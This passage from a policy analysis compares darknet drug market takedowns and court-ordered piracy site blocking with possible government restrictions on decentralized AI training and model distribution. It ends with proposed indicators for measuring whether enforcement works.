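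Users who moved after a closure had traded a median of about $3,900, compared with $390 for those who didn't. Closures therefore mostly drove away casual users. A crackdown on AI models could similarly reduce the number of users greatly but leave most of the committed ones.

About two-thirds of the users who moved in the first week chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade. Police can therefore often guess where users will go next.

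The nine-day average probably makes recovery look too easy. Some of the closed markets were small, so losing them barely affected total trade. The researchers detected recovery by comparing short-term and long-term averages, an indicator that can turn upward before trade regains its old level. The nine-day average also combines closures caused by police raids with those caused by fraud and voluntary closures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement.

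### The police takeover of Hansa

In 2017, police took advantage of displacement. The FBI closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, in early July without announcing its role. Dutch police had secretly taken over a smaller market, Hansa, and many AlphaBay users moved there. The Dutch police turned off the encryption of private messages and collected buyers' addresses. After running Hansa for 27 days, they closed it and announced the operation.

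The Hansa operation gave users reason to suspect that police might be running any market still open, whereas users learn from an ordinary closure only that one market has gone. Sellers who had used Hansa could no longer be sure that their old names were safe, and taking a new name meant losing years of good reviews.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for these effects among 220 vendors who joined the rival Dream Market that July and August. They searched for each vendor's name and encryption key on other markets:

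| Earlier market | Share of new Dream Market vendors |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| Hansa only | 2% |
| Both | 8% |
| No traceable history | 40% |

The paper's text gives AlphaBay's share as 40% and its chart gives 50%, but only the chart's figure fits its count of 131 vendors with a history. About a third of those 131 had changed their name, their key or both. After the Hansa announcement, arrivals from Hansa stopped increasing while the number of vendors without a history kept growing. An earlier factsheet by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, reports that no new vendors registered on July 22 or 23, just after the announcement.

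This is suggestive, but the small number of vendors who moved from Hansa is weak evidence, because Hansa was a much smaller market. If it had one-twentieth as many vendors as AlphaBay and they moved at the same rate, about five or six would have joined Dream Market, and Van Wegberg and Verburgh found about four. They also don't know how many newcomers Dream Market attracted in a normal month, and they can't tell a true newcomer from an old seller who has successfully started over. Their best evidence is the timing, which covers only a few weeks.

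Evidence on total trade is mixed. Security Management's *Sluiting criminele marktplaats leidt tot verplaatsing handel* reports that trade on other sites rose by more than a quarter after the two closures. A year later, Sheridan (2018), in *Dark Web Marketplaces Dissolve Post-AlphaBay, Hansa Takedown*, described a continuing decline of large marketplaces as criminals moved to smaller forums and private chats. Users also tried to restore trust. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* reports that somebody set up a site called DarkNet Trust to verify vendors. Attacking trust probably does more than closing a site, but nobody has shown that the Hansa operation reduced drug sales for long.

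### Hydra and the trade today

The Russian-language market Hydra was a much bigger target. It had received 93% of that year's darknet market revenue when German police closed it in April 2022, according to Chainalysis's *How Darknet Markets and Fraud Shops Fought for Users*. Daily revenue for all markets then fell 89%, from $4.2 million to $447,000. Within weeks, a little-known market called OMG!OMG! took more than half of the remaining trade, and two others later took some of it too. Chainalysis found that drug markets had only partly recovered by the end of the year.

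Its competitor TRM Labs was less impressed by the closure, but by TRM's own figures, daily trade was still about a fifth lower than under Hydra. TRM's *Eight Months After Hydra Shutdown* reports that 12 new Russian-language markets took in $500 million in five months, about 24% more than Hydra had earlier that year. But Hydra had received its roughly $400 million in only 95 days, or $4.2 million a day, compared with about $3.3 million a day for the new markets.

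Chainalysis's annual totals may also overstate the effect of closing Hydra. Revenue halved from $3.1 billion in 2021 to $1.5 billion in 2022, but the 2021 total averages $8.5 million a day, so if the figures cover the same markets, revenue had already halved before the police acted. The Record's *Darknet market revenue plummeted to $1.3 billion in 2022* gives a different total for 2022. Transparency International U.S. (2026) says such private-sector estimates should be treated as "directional rather than definitive".

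Market revenue also leaves out sales that move elsewhere. Robinson (2022) reported in The Moscow Times that Russian drug sales shifted to the messaging app Telegram after Hydra closed, while scams increased and drugs became less pure. An evaluation should count such harms too, since drug laws are partly meant to protect buyers.

Darknet markets are still large businesses. Chainalysis estimated that they and independent drug vendors received nearly $2.6 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, modestly more than in 2024, according to a summary posted by MEXC. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* reports that TRM Labs put the growth in darknet market flows at 20%.

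Global Ledger's *Top Russian Darknet Markets* found that more than $1.85 billion in bitcoin moved through five Russian markets between January and September 2025. The meaning of that figure depends on whether "moved" covers payments both into and out of the markets. In ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, payments in both directions total $4.2 billion, but payments into markets total only $2.0 billion.

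Trade grew in 2025 even though European police closed Archetyp that June. GI-TOC's *An archetypal drug market* describes Archetyp as having over half a million active users and more than 17,000 listings. Closing even a large market therefore need not shrink total trade, though trade might have grown faster without the closure.

### Blocking many piracy sites at once

Film piracy is closer to AI model sharing, because people copy the files for free and many could use a lawful service instead. Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and colleagues studied three rounds of British court orders that made internet providers block piracy sites. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all.

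Blocking The Pirate Bay in 2012 did almost nothing to increase the use of legal services, because users switched to other piracy sites or got around the block. Blocking 19 major sites in 2013 increased affected users' visits to paid streaming services by about 12%. When providers blocked another 53 sites in 2014, visits to those sites fell by about 90% and total piracy among affected users fell by 22%. The film industry helped fund the researchers' center, so the findings warrant some caution, but the comparison of heavy and light users is stronger evidence than most of what exists for darknet enforcement.

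The likely explanation is that users will try one or two alternatives but not twenty. Civitai's ban on models of real people resembled the Pirate Bay order because people could move the deleted models to another host. If the main hosts, archives and model libraries all removed a model in the same week, casual users might give up, especially if a lawful model served the same purpose.

People who supply the files are harder to discourage. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni describe an earlier study of police operations against groups that release pirated films, games and software. The operations caused no significant change in the number of active groups or the number of files released. Many of these groups work for reputation instead of money, much like the people who publish fine-tuned models for free.

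### Testing the comparison with AI

The drug market record is informative about AI only where the two activities work in similar ways.

| Feature | Darknet drug markets | AI development | Whom the difference favors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supply | Sellers must keep shipping drugs | One leaked copy can supply everyone | Developers |
| Starting again | A new site is cheap, and sellers still have their stock | A new frontier model needs a very large investment | The state, for large training runs |
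| Substitutes | Few lawful ones | Many lawful models do most of the same work | The state |
| Aging | Drugs stay in demand | Better models make old ones less attractive | The state, unless the old model is already dangerous |
| Trust | Buyers rely on a seller's reputation | A hash can show that a copy is unaltered | Developers, for published models |
| Evidence | Feedback and payments leave traces | Running a model at home leaves no public record | Developers |

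The first two rows matter most. If police stopped 99% of drug sellers for good, the trade would nearly disappear. But suppose 100 people hold an unpublished model and each has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. After a leak, the state can only slow the model's spread.

A training run is harder to restart than a website. Organizers who lost their chips or investors halfway through a $500 million run might keep the partly trained weights, but they would need comparable hardware to resume. A state therefore has a much better chance of delaying the next large model than of containing one that has already been released.

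The Hansa tactic only partly applies to model development. Contributors to a training run must trust its organizers to pay them and to use their work as promised, so infiltration could discourage them. People who download published weights can use a hash to check that a file matches the original, but not that the original is safe. Police could exploit that doubt by publishing altered models, but lawful users would download them too, and the damage to security could easily outweigh any benefit.

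### Whether restrictions create demand

A crackdown can also publicize the activity it is meant to suppress. Van Wegberg and Verburgh cite work by the sociologist Isak Ladegaard that linked news coverage of the Silk Road closures to higher sales. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found no such effect on the number of new dealers after Operation Onymous, and couldn't tell whether sales later grew because of publicity or because the markets were already growing.

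Something similar may have happened with AI in June 2026. An investor reported that tokens of decentralized AI projects rose after a US order on access to Anthropic's models. The order could plausibly have caused the rise, because a developer who fears losing access to a company's model has reason to want one that no government can withdraw. But investors can profit from such stories, and a rise in token prices doesn't show that anyone trained or used a decentralized model.

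A proper test would compare these tokens with other cryptocurrencies over the same days. If these tokens rose 20% while similar ones rose 15%, the order could explain at most about 5 percentage points of the rise. The test would also check whether more people joined training runs or used the finished models in the following months. A lasting rise in token prices would matter even if speculators caused it, because networks that pay in tokens could then afford more chips.

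### Indicators for AI

An agency should start measuring before it enforces a rule, and should decide in advance what would count as success. These five indicators would cover most of what it needs:

| Indicator | Starting point | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest decentralized run | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP (March 2026) | Growth falls well below fivefold a year | Growth continues or speeds up, especially past a legal threshold |
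| Lag behind the frontier | In early 2026, the best model matched one from 2023 | The lag holds or widens | The lag shrinks |
| Active contributors | About 24 at a time for Covenant-72B and 60 outside machines for Pluralis-8B | The total across all networks falls and stays down | Contributors leave one network and soon appear in another |
| Downloads of banned models | No public total | Downloads fall across hosts, archives and torrents together | Downloads fall on the main host but rise elsewhere |
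| Price of untracked chips | No reliable public series | The premium over the legal price rises while sales fall | The premium shrinks, or sales grow despite it |

At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would reach about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by March 2027. If the largest run falls short of that, enforcement might have worked, but one company could also have run out of money. With so few large runs, the agency would have to investigate what stopped particular projects instead of relying on the trend.

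Finished training runs are a better guide to activity than a network's advertised speed. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the effective speed of the Covenant AI network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Covenant-72B's total compute, spread over about 80 days, averages 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The two figures may count different things, but a thirteenfold gap is large enough to mislead a regulator.

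The lag between decentralized and frontier models also needs careful interpretation, since it can shrink because frontier companies slow down. An agency should test decentralized models directly as well as comparing them with the frontier, because a model that can already help someone cause a catastrophe is dangerous even if the best models are three years ahead.

Counts of contributors and downloads are easy to inflate, because one person can hold many keys or download a model repeatedly. Download counts also don't measure how often people run a model afterwards. The agency could supplement these counts with surveys and reports of crimes that involved the model.

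Chip prices can show whether controls are making evasion more expensive. If a chip costs $30,000 legally and $45,000 without records, the buyer pays a 50% premium to avoid the registry. That premium could also rise because more people want untracked chips, so the agency needs to estimate how many are sold. If the premium rises and sales fall, fewer buyers are probably willing or able to evade the controls.
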